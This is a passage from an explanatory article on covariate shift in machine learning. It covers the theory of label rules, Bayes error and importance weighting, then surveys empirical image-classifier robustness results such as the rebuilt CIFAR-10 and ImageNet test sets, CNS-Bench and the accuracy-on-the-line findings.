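# Why neural networks often stay accurate under covariate shift, and when they fail

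## What covariate shift is, and what it can and cannot change

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that a predictive model receives while the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) In supervised learning, an algorithm fits a model to labelled examples so that the model can predict labels for new inputs. Textbook theory assumes that the examples and the new inputs come from the same distribution, but often they don't. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ demographically, though the link between symptoms and disease is the same.

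Large neural networks often keep much of their accuracy under covariate shift, but sometimes they lose a great deal of it. Researchers have several competing explanations, which are easy to confuse because the error that remains after a shift can come from four different sources. We need some terms to distinguish these sources.

Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) illustrates covariate shift with smoking. The input X is a person's recent smoking habits, and the label Y is whether that person develops lung cancer within five years. When a government bans smoking in public, fewer people smoke heavily, so the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes. The risk to someone who still smokes a pack a day doesn't change, because other people's habits don't affect it (Storkey sets passive smoking aside). The risks for all possible smoking habits make up the label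 rule P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the full input.

Training data come from the source distribution, and people later use the model on data from the target distribution. In covariate shift, the two distributions differ in P(X) but share P(Y|X). *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) takes this definition from Hidetoshi Shimodaira (2000).

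Whether a shift counts as covariate shift depends partly on which variables the full input X includes. Suppose asbestos also raises the risk, and more people in the target country have worked with it. If X records both smoking and asbestos exposure, only P(X) has changed. If X records only smoking, the same smoking habits go with a higher risk in the target country, so the label rule has changed. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, list such unrecorded factors among the causes of a changed label rule.

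### Label shift, and a changed label rule

In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within each label, stays fixed. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook D2L, gives the example of diagnosing diseases from their symptoms as the prevalence of the diseases changes. A flu outbreak changes how many patients have flu but not the symptoms flu causes. It also changes the label rule, P(Y|X), because a patient with the same cough is now more likely to have flu. If the input completely determines the label, however, P(Y|X) is already 0 or 1 and a change in prevalence can't change it, so label shift and covariate shift can occur together.

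A label rule can also change because the labels change meaning, which D2L calls concept shift. Its example is the name for soft drinks, which varies across the United States. A model that has learned one region's word will be wrong where people use a different word, no matter how well it learned the first. The usual remedy is to collect new labels.

### The best classifier and the best available one

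The Bayes classifier picks the most probable label at each input, so no function classifies more accurately. It still makes mistakes wherever the input leaves the label uncertain, and its error rate is called the Bayes error.

Suppose that 10% of heavy smokers and 1% of everyone else develop lung cancer within five years. If X records only smoking habits, the Bayes classifier predicts "no cancer" for everybody, and it is wrong about 10% of the heavy smokers and 1% of the rest. Its predictions don't depend on how many heavy smokers are in the population, so covariate shift cannot change the Bayes classifier on any input that both source and target produce. Tian (2024) gives the same argument in *Lecture 3* for models that output probabilities: the true label rule has the lowest expected loss at every input, so it also has the lowest average loss under any input distribution.

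The Bayes classifier can stay the same even if the label rule changes somewhat. In another chapter of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Matthias Hein works out how much the rule can change. He studies sample selection, as when a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan but has labels only for the applicants it approved. Each example from the target population enters the source data with some probability. If that probability depends only on the input, the result is covariate shift. If it also depends on the label, the label rule differs between the source and the target.

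Take two labels, positive and negative. Let k₊ and k₋ be the probabilities that a positive and a negative example at input x enter the source data. Hein's selection index is

s = (k₊ − k₋) / (k₊ + k₋).

Let m be the source probability of the positive label at x minus that of the negative label. The same difference in the target is then (m − s) / (1 − s·m). As long as k₊ and k₋ are both above zero, the two Bayes classifiers agree at x exactly when

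|m| ≥ sign(m) · s.

The best prediction changes only when selection favours the label that already leads in the source, and does so by more than that label's lead. If 80% of the source examples at some input are positive, m is 0.6. Suppose positives were three times as likely as negatives to enter the data. Then s is 0.5, the true share of positives is 57%, and the best prediction is still "positive". If they were five times as likely, s would be 0.67, the true share would be 44%, and the best prediction would flip. Covariate shift is the case where s is zero everywhere. Hein also shows that if s never exceeds δ in size, using the source's Bayes classifier on the target raises the error rate by at most δ times the share of target inputs for which |m| is below δ. If δ is 0.1 and 5% of target inputs have |m| below 0.1, the increase is at most half a percentage point.

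The condition that k₊ and k₋ both exceed zero is easy to break. D2L describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from sick patients but could not easily get them from healthy older men, so it took blood from university students instead. D2L classifies this as extreme covariate shift, but by the definition above it is worse than that, because the startup had almost no samples from healthy older men. In its data, being an older man was therefore almost enough to determine the diagnosis, which is not true among real patients.

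Covariate shift leaves the Bayes classifier unchanged, but it can still do harm because training searches only a model class, the set of functions that a given model can represent as its parameters vary. The ideal classifier for a distribution is the most accurate member of that class under that distribution, so it can change when P(X) changes. Hein explains that a classifier of large capacity can fit the label rule at almost every input separately, so the frequency of each input hardly matters. A classifier of small capacity has to accept errors in one region to avoid them in another, and P(X) determines which choice gives the fewest errors. Storkey gives the simplest case, a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve, where the best line for the whole range is a poor fit for either end. In an example from Hein, a pure covariate shift leaves a linear classifier less accurate than coin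 flips.

A model class is well-specified if it contains the true label rule and misspecified otherwise. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that in well-specified regression, ordinary training still converges to the right answer under suitably well-behaved covariate shifts, but theorists understand the combination of shift and misspecification much less well. Convergence describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) notes that with finite data, the learned approximation to the Bayes classifier "might be arbitrarily bad" on the target, even though the Bayes classifier itself remains optimal.

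### Importance weighting

If the trouble is that the source gives inputs the wrong frequencies, an obvious repair is to correct the frequencies. Write p(x) for the probability of an input under the source and q(x) for its probability under the target. The density ratio is w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by this ratio. Kimura and Hino derive the identity that justifies it. For a classifier h with loss ℓ,

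expected target loss = Σ q(x) P(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y)

= Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · P(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y)

= expected source value of w(x) ℓ(h(x), y).

The sums run over all inputs and labels, and become integrals when inputs are continuous. The step to the last line uses the covariate shift assumption that P(Y|X) is the same in source and target. In the smoking example, suppose 10% of the source population and 30% of the target population smoke heavily. Heavy smokers then get a weight of 3 and everyone else a weight of 7/9. The classifier that always predicts "no cancer" has a source error of 1.9%. Its weighted source error is 0.1 × 3 × 10% + 0.9 × 7/9 × 1%, or 3.7%, which equals its target error.

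In practice, the density ratio is unknown. D2L describes a common way to estimate it by training a second classifier on equal numbers of source and target inputs to tell them apart. If the classifier gives probability r that an input came from the target, the estimated density ratio for that input is r/(1 − r). The method needs target inputs but no target labels.

Minimising the weighted loss over a model class leads towards the target's ideal classifier instead of the source's. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) recommends weighting for over-constrained models, which may fit the data well only in some regions. Storkey argues that reweighting a straight line discounts most of the training data and fits the line to the region the target uses, so weighting allows a simpler model where a richer one would also have worked. He considers this a saving in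 computation rather than a fundamental gain in modelling. Kimura and Hino note that weighting is numerically unstable in small samples. Hein expects the weights neither to help nor to harm high-capacity classifiers once data are plentiful, which is roughly how large networks behave.

### Inputs the source never produces

All of this assumes that the source can produce every input the target can. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines it as the set of points whose every neighbourhood, however small, has positive probability. When the target produces an input that the source cannot, p(x) is zero, so the weight on that input would have to be infinite, and there is no training example to apply it to.

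Outside the source support, we cannot use source data to test whether the label rule is unchanged. Chen and Xia show that more source data would not help, because a source distribution determines P(Y|X) only up to sets of inputs that have zero source probability. Any label rule outside the support is consistent with the source distribution, so the average difference between "the source rule" and "the target rule" over target inputs can take arbitrary values. Cai and colleagues therefore compare label rules only on inputs common to both distributions.

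People still assume that the label rule stays the same on new inputs, often with good reason. D2L illustrates covariate shift with a model that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them. The source data contain no cartoons, so they can't be used to check the label rule for cartoons. The assumption rests on knowing that people call a drawn cat a cat. A choice of model class can supply a similar assumption. Slides from the University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024) show a straight line fitted to source data and extended past them. The extension is right if the true relation is linear and wrong if it curves. A relation that is straight over the source inputs and bends just beyond them would produce the same training data as a linear one.

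Hein writes that without further assumptions "we cannot hope to make any useful predictions" on such inputs. Neural networks still label many of them correctly, so something in the model class, the training procedure or the training data must serve as the missing assumption.

### Four sources of target error

The error of a learned model on the target can now be split up. Start from the Bayes classifier, go on to the target's ideal classifier, then to the source's ideal classifier, then to the model that training actually delivered, and record the change in target error at each step:

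target error of the learned model =

1. the Bayes error on the target
2. \+ (target error of the target's ideal classifier − Bayes error on the target)
3. \+ (target error of the source's ideal classifier − target error of the target's ideal classifier)
4. \+ (target error of the learned model − target error of the source's ideal classifier).

Everything except the last quantity cancels, so the equation holds for any model and any shift. Term 1 rises when the target has more inputs whose label is uncertain even to someone who knows the label rule. Term 2 rises when the label rule over the target's inputs is too complicated for the model class. Term 3 rises when input frequencies differ so much between source and target that the model class's best classifier for the source does poorly on the target. Term 4 rises when too little data or imperfect fitting produces a classifier that does worse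 on the target than the best classifier for the source.

Terms 1 to 3 cannot be negative, but term 4 can be, because the source's ideal classifier is the best only on the source. A model that differs slightly from it may do better on the target.

If the model class contains the Bayes classifier, term 2 is zero. If the source also covers every input that the target can produce, term 3 is zero, and anything the shift adds must come through terms 1 and 4. Coverage matters because without it, many classifiers can tie for best on the source but disagree on inputs the source doesn't cover. One of them must then be chosen by convention as the source's ideal classifier, and whatever that choice adds to term 3 it subtracts from term 4.

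Term 1 should be suspected more often than it is. In the smoking example, the error of the best possible classifier rises from 1.9% on the source to 3.7% on the target because the target has more people whose outcome is uncertain given the input. This happens with the same prediction for every person and no fault in the model. Retraining on the same input variables could not reduce this error. A shift in the opposite direction can make a model look better on the target even though it hasn't improved.

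One cannot tell from a measured drop in accuracy alone how much of it is of this kind. Cai and colleagues study a model that predicts employment from census data, with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. They divide such a drop into the parts caused by inputs that were already hard in the source and became more frequent, by a changed label rule, and by inputs that were rare or absent in training. These parts can be estimated from data, but "hard" here means that this particular model has a high loss on those inputs. The loss may be high because the inputs are truly ambiguous or because the model failed to learn the rule, and a better model with the same inputs can fix only the second problem.

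## How much accuracy networks lose when inputs change

Saying that a network "stays accurate" requires some measure of loss, and the two obvious measures can disagree. Suppose a shift takes one classifier from 97% accuracy to 93%, and another from 93% to 85%. The first loses four percentage points and the second loses eight, so the first looks twice as robust. But its error rate has gone from 3% to 7%, a factor of 2.3, while the other's has gone from 7% to 15%, a factor of 2.1. By that measure the first classifier did slightly worse. These are real figures, rounded, from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*

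### New pictures of the same things

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, such as "airplane", "cat" and "truck". Its makers took the pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures sorted by search keyword. By 2018 researchers had spent years tuning classifiers against the same 10,000 test pictures, and Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether the classifiers would score as well on new ones.

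"Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?" describes a new test set of roughly 2,000 pictures. The researchers traced CIFAR-10's pictures back to their keywords and selected new pictures with the same proportion of each keyword. Matching the keywords matters because the mix within a class can be unexpected. The most common keyword for "airplane", for example, is "stealth bomber". One researcher picked candidates by following the original labelling instructions, and a second removed the unclear ones. They also removed near-duplicates of pictures already in CIFAR-10. They didn't run any classifier on the new pictures until they had finished collecting them.

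All 30 classifiers were less accurate on the new test set. VGG and ResNet, two widely used families of network, fell from about 93% to about 85%, and the best classifier fell from 97% to 93%. Retuning the training settings recovered only about 0.6 percentage points.

The same group then rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*). They gathered 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded in about the same period as the originals, and paid crowd workers to pick those that showed the right class. Most networks lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. The classifier with the highest original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an early deep network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

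The drop in accuracy had three possible explanations. The first was chance, but with 10,000 photographs, chance accounts for only about one percentage point in either direction. The second was that years of tuning had overfitted the networks to the old test photographs. In that case, the newer networks, which had been through more tuning, should have lost the most accuracy, but they tended to lose less. (The researchers concede that this comparison would not reveal overfitting that caused the same drop in every network.) The remaining explanation was some difference between the old photographs and the new ones.

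To see how much such a difference could matter, Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test set from the same pool of Flickr photographs. They chose photographs by selection frequency, the share of workers who accepted a photograph as an example of its class. The original ImageNet photographs averaged 0.71.

| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
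|---|---|---|
| To match the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets were checked by hand for wrong labels, so accuracy can vary by 14 points depending on which correctly labelled photographs of the same things are chosen from the same website.

The accuracy drop in the first row still looks odd, because the new photographs matched the old ones on selection frequency. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching itself. Only about ten workers rated each photograph, so the measured frequency is noisy. A photograph from the unfiltered Flickr pool that scored 0.75 was probably a worse example of its class that scored high by chance. An ImageNet photograph with the same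 score had already passed one round of filtering, so its score was less likely to be inflated.

Engstrom and colleagues work this out in a simplified model. If the true frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution on Flickr and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet, then matching with n workers per photograph produces a mixture:

n/(n + α + β) parts ImageNet distribution, and (α + β)/(n + α + β) parts Flickr distribution.

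With ten workers and α = β = 2, about 29% of the "matched" set still follows the unfiltered distribution. When measured again with 40 workers per photograph, the original photographs averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. After correcting for the bias, 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

This is nearly a pure covariate shift, but probably not quite. The labels meant the same thing in both collections, and the main difference is which photographs were included. However, workers judged each photograph together with a proposed label, so selection depended on the label as well as the input, which is the case Hein analysed. Suppose 70% of people accept a photograph as a mug and 30% accept it as a cup. A strict filter admits it only as a mug, whereas a lenient one admits it under either label, so the label rule for that photograph differs between the two datasets.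 This matters only for ambiguous photographs.

The accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 doesn't seem to come from greater ambiguity in the new images, which would raise the Bayes error. Recht and colleagues asked people to classify the old and new images that were hardest for the models, and people did about equally well on both.

### Noise, blur and skewed classes

An easier way to make a shifted test set is to damage existing photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) did this with ImageNet to create ImageNet-C. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) criticises the choice of corruptions in ImageNet-C, which has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no rotated, displaced or partly hidden objects.

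Hendrycks and Dietterich also introduced a relative measure of robustness. It is the number of extra errors a network makes on corrupted photographs, summed over several degrees of severity and divided by the same sum for AlexNet. They found that corruption added about as many errors to the much more accurate ResNets as to AlexNet, so relative robustness had barely changed.

Mild corruption is close to covariate shift, since a slightly blurred photo of a hen should still be labeled "hen". Heavy blur may also raise the Bayes error, but we can't tell by how much because nobody knows the true label rule for real photographs.

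In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating the pictures themselves. They trained a normalizing flow for each of three classes (cats, dogs and wild animals). A normalizing flow is a type of generator that also gives the exact probability of producing any particular picture. Applying Bayes' rule to these probabilities gives the exact label rule for the generated pictures, on which the Bayes error is 0.23%.

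In one experiment, a ResNet-50 was trained on 5,000 generated images, which were altered in various ways, and always tested on the same 2,000 clean ones. Skewing the classes from equal shares to 70%, 20% and 10% lowered accuracy by 0.28 points. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, lowered it by 0.1 points, and noise of 0.10 lowered it by 2 points. With noise of 0.15, accuracy fell from 97.7% to 76.9%. The last figure is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 13 points, so the size of that drop is only a rough estimate.

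The networks were trained on noisy images and tested on clean ones, the reverse of ImageNet-C. They scored 98.0% on held-out noisy images but averaged 76.9% on clean ones, so their high accuracy on noisy images gave no sign of the drop.

The target never changed, so its Bayes error stayed at 0.23%, and ambiguity accounts for almost none of the 23% error. The network trained on clean pictures had an error of 2.3% on the same test, so the model class contains a good classifier for the target. Nearly all of the lost accuracy must come from terms 3 and 4 of the earlier split. Either noisy training favoured a classifier that does badly on clean pictures, or training happened to produce one.

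Khorasani and colleagues call the noise a covariate shift, but adding noise generally changes the label rule too. A noisy picture could have come from many clean ones, and its label probabilities average over all of them. For example, suppose there is one input and equally many cats and dogs, with cats clustered around −1 and dogs around +1, each with a variance of 0.5. An input of 0.5 is a dog with probability 88%. After adding noise with a variance of 0.5, the same input is a dog with probability only 73%. The best guess is still "dog", but the noise could also move the boundary if the two clusters had different spreads. Khorasani and colleagues don't report how much the noise changed the label rule in their data.

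Their main comparison also doesn't support their conclusion that noise does far more harm than skewed classes at a comparable KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. According to their appendix, they computed the divergence from label frequencies alone. Noise doesn't change label frequencies, so the recorded divergence for the noisy sets with balanced classes is practically zero, and the experiment can't show that the two shifts were of similar size. The tiny effect of skewed classes is also not very surprising, since the correct label is almost always clear from the picture alone.

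### Turning up the snow

A single accuracy figure for "snow" doesn't show whether a classifier fails in a flurry or only in a blizzard. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) built *CNS-Bench*, a test with adjustable severity. They adapted Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, to imitate ImageNet photographs of 100 classes. They then chose 14 changes: six kinds of weather or dirty air, such as snow and fog, and eight styles, such as cartoon and tattoo. For each combination of class and change, they trained a small add-on to the generator with an adjustable strength. For snow, raising the strength from 0 to 2.5 adds more and more snow while keeping the rest of the picture much the same.

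This lets researchers record a failure point for each picture, which is the lowest strength at which a given classifier gets it wrong. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers on about 192,000 pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of them, averaged over all 14 changes. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B were trained on ImageNet, while CLIP and DINOv2 were first trained on broader collections of pictures.

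| Classifier | Strength 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 87 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 82 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-L) | 92 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 86 |

ResNet-50, CLIP and DINOv2 all lose little accuracy up to strength 1. After that, ResNet-50's accuracy falls quickly, while the two broadly trained models, CLIP and DINOv2, lose less. Which of those two is more robust again depends on the measure. CLIP loses fewer points of accuracy, and on Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative measure, where lower is better, it scores 0.23, compared with 0.35 for DINOv2 and 0.95 for ResNet-50. But DINOv2 gives more correct answers at every strength, so a user would normally prefer it.

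The averages also hide differences between types of change. Failures in snow build up gradually, whereas failures on cartoons cluster around strength 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may begin to answer "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. If so, some of these errors reflect ambiguous labels, since a cartoon hen could fairly be labelled "hen" or "comic book". The ranking of networks can also change, as when a standard vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) went from doing better than its rivals to doing worse as pictures came to look more like paintings.

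CNS-Bench is about as close to a pure covariate shift as generated pictures are likely to get, but it has flaws. Strong changes sometimes destroy the object, so an automatic filter discards such pictures. A user study found that about 1% of the remaining pictures no longer showed their class. In a separate check against human labels, the filter also discarded 12% of the valid pictures. The filter compares pictures using CLIP and DINOv2, which are also among the models under test. A picture that confuses those two is presumably more likely to be discarded, which may raise their scores somewhat. CNS-Bench also warns that the generator can change other things along with the snow.

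### One pixel to the left

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) studied a change that no human would notice. Classifiers usually receive a 224-by-224-pixel crop of a slightly larger photograph. Shifman and Weiss moved the crop by one pixel, which is roughly the effect of turning the camera very slightly. A sideways move removes one column of pixels at one edge of the picture and adds a new column at the other.

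Shifman and Weiss tested one-pixel shifts on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The models included DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned pictures. A random one-pixel shift changed OpenCLIP's answer for 5.6% of the photographs and DINOv2's for 2.4%. With the worst one-pixel shift for each photograph, the shares rose to 14.6% for OpenCLIP and 6.5% for DINOv2.

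The more alarming figure in Shifman and Weiss's abstract, about 40%, concerns the list of numbers a network computes internally to represent a picture. They used this representation to find the most similar photograph among 1,300 of the same class, and for about 40% of test photographs, at least one one-pixel shift led to a different match. This doesn't mean the label changed, since a network can easily match a shifted photograph to a different golf ball and still answer "golf ball".

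A changed prediction doesn't necessarily lower accuracy, because it can also correct a wrong answer or replace it with another wrong one. Photographers don't aim to the nearest pixel, so a random one-pixel shift leaves the distribution of photographs practically the same. There is therefore almost no covariate shift, and average accuracy should hardly change. The test measures how consistently a classifier labels an individual picture when it is shifted, and average accuracy can hide inconsistency.

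The worst-shift figures come from an adversarial test, which differs from a test of drift. Under drift, the target distribution produces inputs without regard to the classifier's weaknesses, and we care about average accuracy over those inputs. An adversary searches the permitted changes to each input for one that makes the classifier fail. For the same pictures and permitted shifts, an adversary must succeed at least as often as random shifts do. DINOv2's figure rose from 2.4% under random shifts to 6.5% under the worst shifts, even though the adversary could move the picture by only one pixel. An adversary that can alter every pixel slightly has far more changes to choose from. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* cites earlier work showing that networks can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attack.

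Resistance to adversarial attacks doesn't reliably carry over to other changes in the inputs. Recht and colleagues tested a network trained to withstand small adversarial changes on their rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set. It did about as well as expected from its accuracy on the original test set, with no extra benefit from the training. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence, which attackers had already learned to bypass, gave substantial protection against common perturbations.

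### Shifts from the field

Researchers like to test networks with added noise and generated snow because they can control these changes, but success on such tests may not carry over to natural shifts. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones.

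*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of shifts that occur in actual use. In one task, a classifier has to recognise tumour tissue on slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. In another, it has to name the animals in photographs from wildlife cameras at new sites. Such shifts are rarely pure covariate shifts. A new camera site has a different background and usually a different mix of animals, so the label frequencies change too. The drop in accuracy on a task like this is close to what a user would experience, but it doesn't show how much of the drop is due to covariate shift.

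Accuracy under shift is informative only when reported with the kind of shift, its severity and how the test images were chosen, so it makes little sense to give a network a single robustness score. ResNet-50 loses about two points of accuracy at one strength of CNS-Bench and nearly twenty at another. On the rebuilt ImageNet, the average classifier gained two points or lost twelve, depending on which correctly labelled photographs were in the test set. All these measurements come from image classifiers, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers from language models.

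## Why accuracy on shifted inputs rises with accuracy on familiar ones

Across these different tests, the classifiers that do best on familiar pictures usually do best on shifted ones too. When Recht and colleagues plotted their 30 classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their accuracy on the rebuilt test set, now known as CIFAR-10.1, the points fell close to a straight line. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old pictures went with about 1.7 extra points on the new ones. Robustness may therefore come mostly from ordinary accuracy, in which case the way to get a more robust network is to find a more accurate one.

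### Three thousand models

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested how far the pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours (which labels an input according to the most similar training examples) to large modern networks. They varied the training settings, the length of training and the amount of data, and measured each model's accuracy on a source and a target test set.

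The plots use the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, to stretch the accuracy scale near 100%, because equal gains in accuracy are harder to make there. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so the transform turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed target accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

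| Source | Target | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, pictures from ImageNet) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with added fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite pictures, 2002–2013 | Satellite pictures, 2016–2018 (worst region) | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras at new sites, models first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
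| Wildlife cameras | Cameras at new sites, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10, longer training, different settings or more data moved models along the line relating source accuracy to target accuracy, but not off it. Even models trained on only 1% of the training images lay on the same line. Older theory gives no reason to expect this. It bounds the gap between source and target accuracy by a distance between the two distributions, which only confines models to a band around equal accuracy. The real models had much lower accuracy on the target than on the source, and they stayed very close to the line.

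Some shifts produced no such line. On Camelyon17, the WILDS task of finding tumour tissue on slides from a new hospital, models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Much of this spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs. When Miller and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10's test images, R² fell to 0.44.

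A wider survey, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* by Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, found the line less often. They took networks already trained on ImageNet, trained them further on a source dataset and tested them on a related target, covering 172 pairs of datasets and over 31,000 networks. On some pairs, target accuracy rose with source accuracy along a clear line. On others, networks with almost the same source accuracy differed widely on the target, every network failed on the target, or the two accuracies showed no clear relation.

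Wenzel and colleagues also compared how well different measurements on the source predict networks' ranking on the target. Source accuracy predicted it better than resistance to adversarial attack, accuracy on artificially corrupted pictures, or calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches how often it is right. The other measures added little: when the researchers predicted target accuracy from source accuracy, the remaining differences correlated only weakly with them. Accuracy on other shifted datasets for the same task predicted better than source accuracy, so it is the better choice when such data is available.

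### Accuracy beyond the line

If more accurate networks do better under shift anyway, a new training method can look robust merely because it raises accuracy everywhere. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = target accuracy of f − β(source accuracy of f),

where β(x) is the target accuracy that ordinary models with source accuracy x achieve.

Suppose ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the source get 69% on the target, and those with 90% on the source get 80% on the target. Network A gets 80% on the source and 75% on the target, so its effective robustness is 75 − 69 = 6 points. Network B gets 90% on the source and 76% on the target, so its effective robustness is 76 − 80 = −4 points. B is still the better choice for use on the target, because it is one point more accurate there.

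Because of cases like this, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in target accuracy caused by a training method. In one test, they scored networks on the worst of several neighbouring video frames. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. On average, they did better on this test than their low accuracy on familiar inputs predicted, but worse than they would have done without the adversarial training. Miller and colleagues show that replacing some of a classifier's answers with random guesses also raises effective robustness. The mixture lies above the probit line, although it is less accurate than the original classifier on both test sets.

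The highly accurate ImageNet networks that were above the line on natural shifts were mainly trained on far more data. Three of Taori and colleagues' examples were 1.1 to 2.1 points above it, which is small compared with the drops of 11 to 14 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. Another network, trained on 300 million pictures, was slightly below the line.

### Why the points line up

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) derives a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar inputs and accuracy on shifted ones, assuming that better classifiers rarely misclassify inputs that worse ones get right and that the shift is not too large.

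Take three classifiers with source accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and suppose that each one gets right everything that the less accurate ones get right. The source inputs then fall into four groups:

- 60% that all three classifiers get right
- 10% that only the second and third get right
- 10% that only the third gets right
- 20% that none of them gets right.

A shift changes the sizes of these groups. Moving from the first classifier to the second gains exactly the inputs in the second group, on the source and on the target. So the line joining those two classifiers on the plot has the slope

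target share of the second group / source share of the second group.

Likewise, the slope from the second classifier to the third depends only on the third group. The three points lie on a straight line exactly when both groups grow or shrink by the same factor.

If the factors differ a little, the points bend a little. Suppose that neither group shrinks by more than a fraction δ₁ or grows by more than a fraction δ₂. Let a and b be the source accuracy gaps between neighbouring classifiers. The middle classifier's target accuracy then differs from the line through the outer two by at most

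(δ₁ + δ₂) · ab / (a + b).

With δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.2 and gaps of 10 percentage points, this is two percentage points. A line drawn between the plotted points, rather than through the outer two, misses each of them by at most one percentage point.

Neither condition is enough without the other. If the classifiers are perfectly ordered but the shift is large, with the second group growing from 10% to 40%, the first shrinking to 50% and the third vanishing, target accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%. The middle classifier is then 20 points above the line. For the case where the three classifiers instead make their mistakes independently, Mania and Sra construct a shift no larger than the one from ImageNet to its rebuilt test set. It gives target accuracies of 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle classifier 16 points below the line. With perfect ordering, a shift of that size could have moved it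 by at most 5.5 points.

Real classifiers come close to being ordered. Mania and Sra compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. In every pair, the less accurate classifier was right and the other wrong on fewer than 9% of the pictures, and in three quarters of the pairs the figure was below 5%. They then ran a numerical search using 5% as the limit and the measured size of the ImageNet shift, and found that classifiers with 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy must all lie within about four points of some line. All 66 classifiers actually lie within about one point of the probit line, so the argument explains a rough line but not one this tight. It's also weaker for CIFAR-10, where some of the rarer groups more than doubled in size.

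If classifiers are roughly ordered, a slope of 1.7 on CIFAR-10.1 means that the pictures separating better classifiers from worse ones are about 1.7 times as common there as in the original test set. A covariate shift can produce such a slope by including more of the pictures that weaker classifiers tend to get wrong. All classifiers then lose accuracy, but their ranking stays the same. Mania and Sra leave open why such different models get the same pictures right. The cause could be their shared training data or some similarity between the model classes.

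### When noise breaks the line

Miller and colleagues offer a second explanation, which also predicts some of the exceptions. There are two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Given the label, the input is a point in d dimensions from a round Gaussian cluster with mean yμ and standard deviation σ. The shift changes the mean and the spread to

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ,

where Δ is a random direction of length 1. Consider a linear classifier that predicts the sign of θ·x. Its source accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), and putting in the shifted values gives

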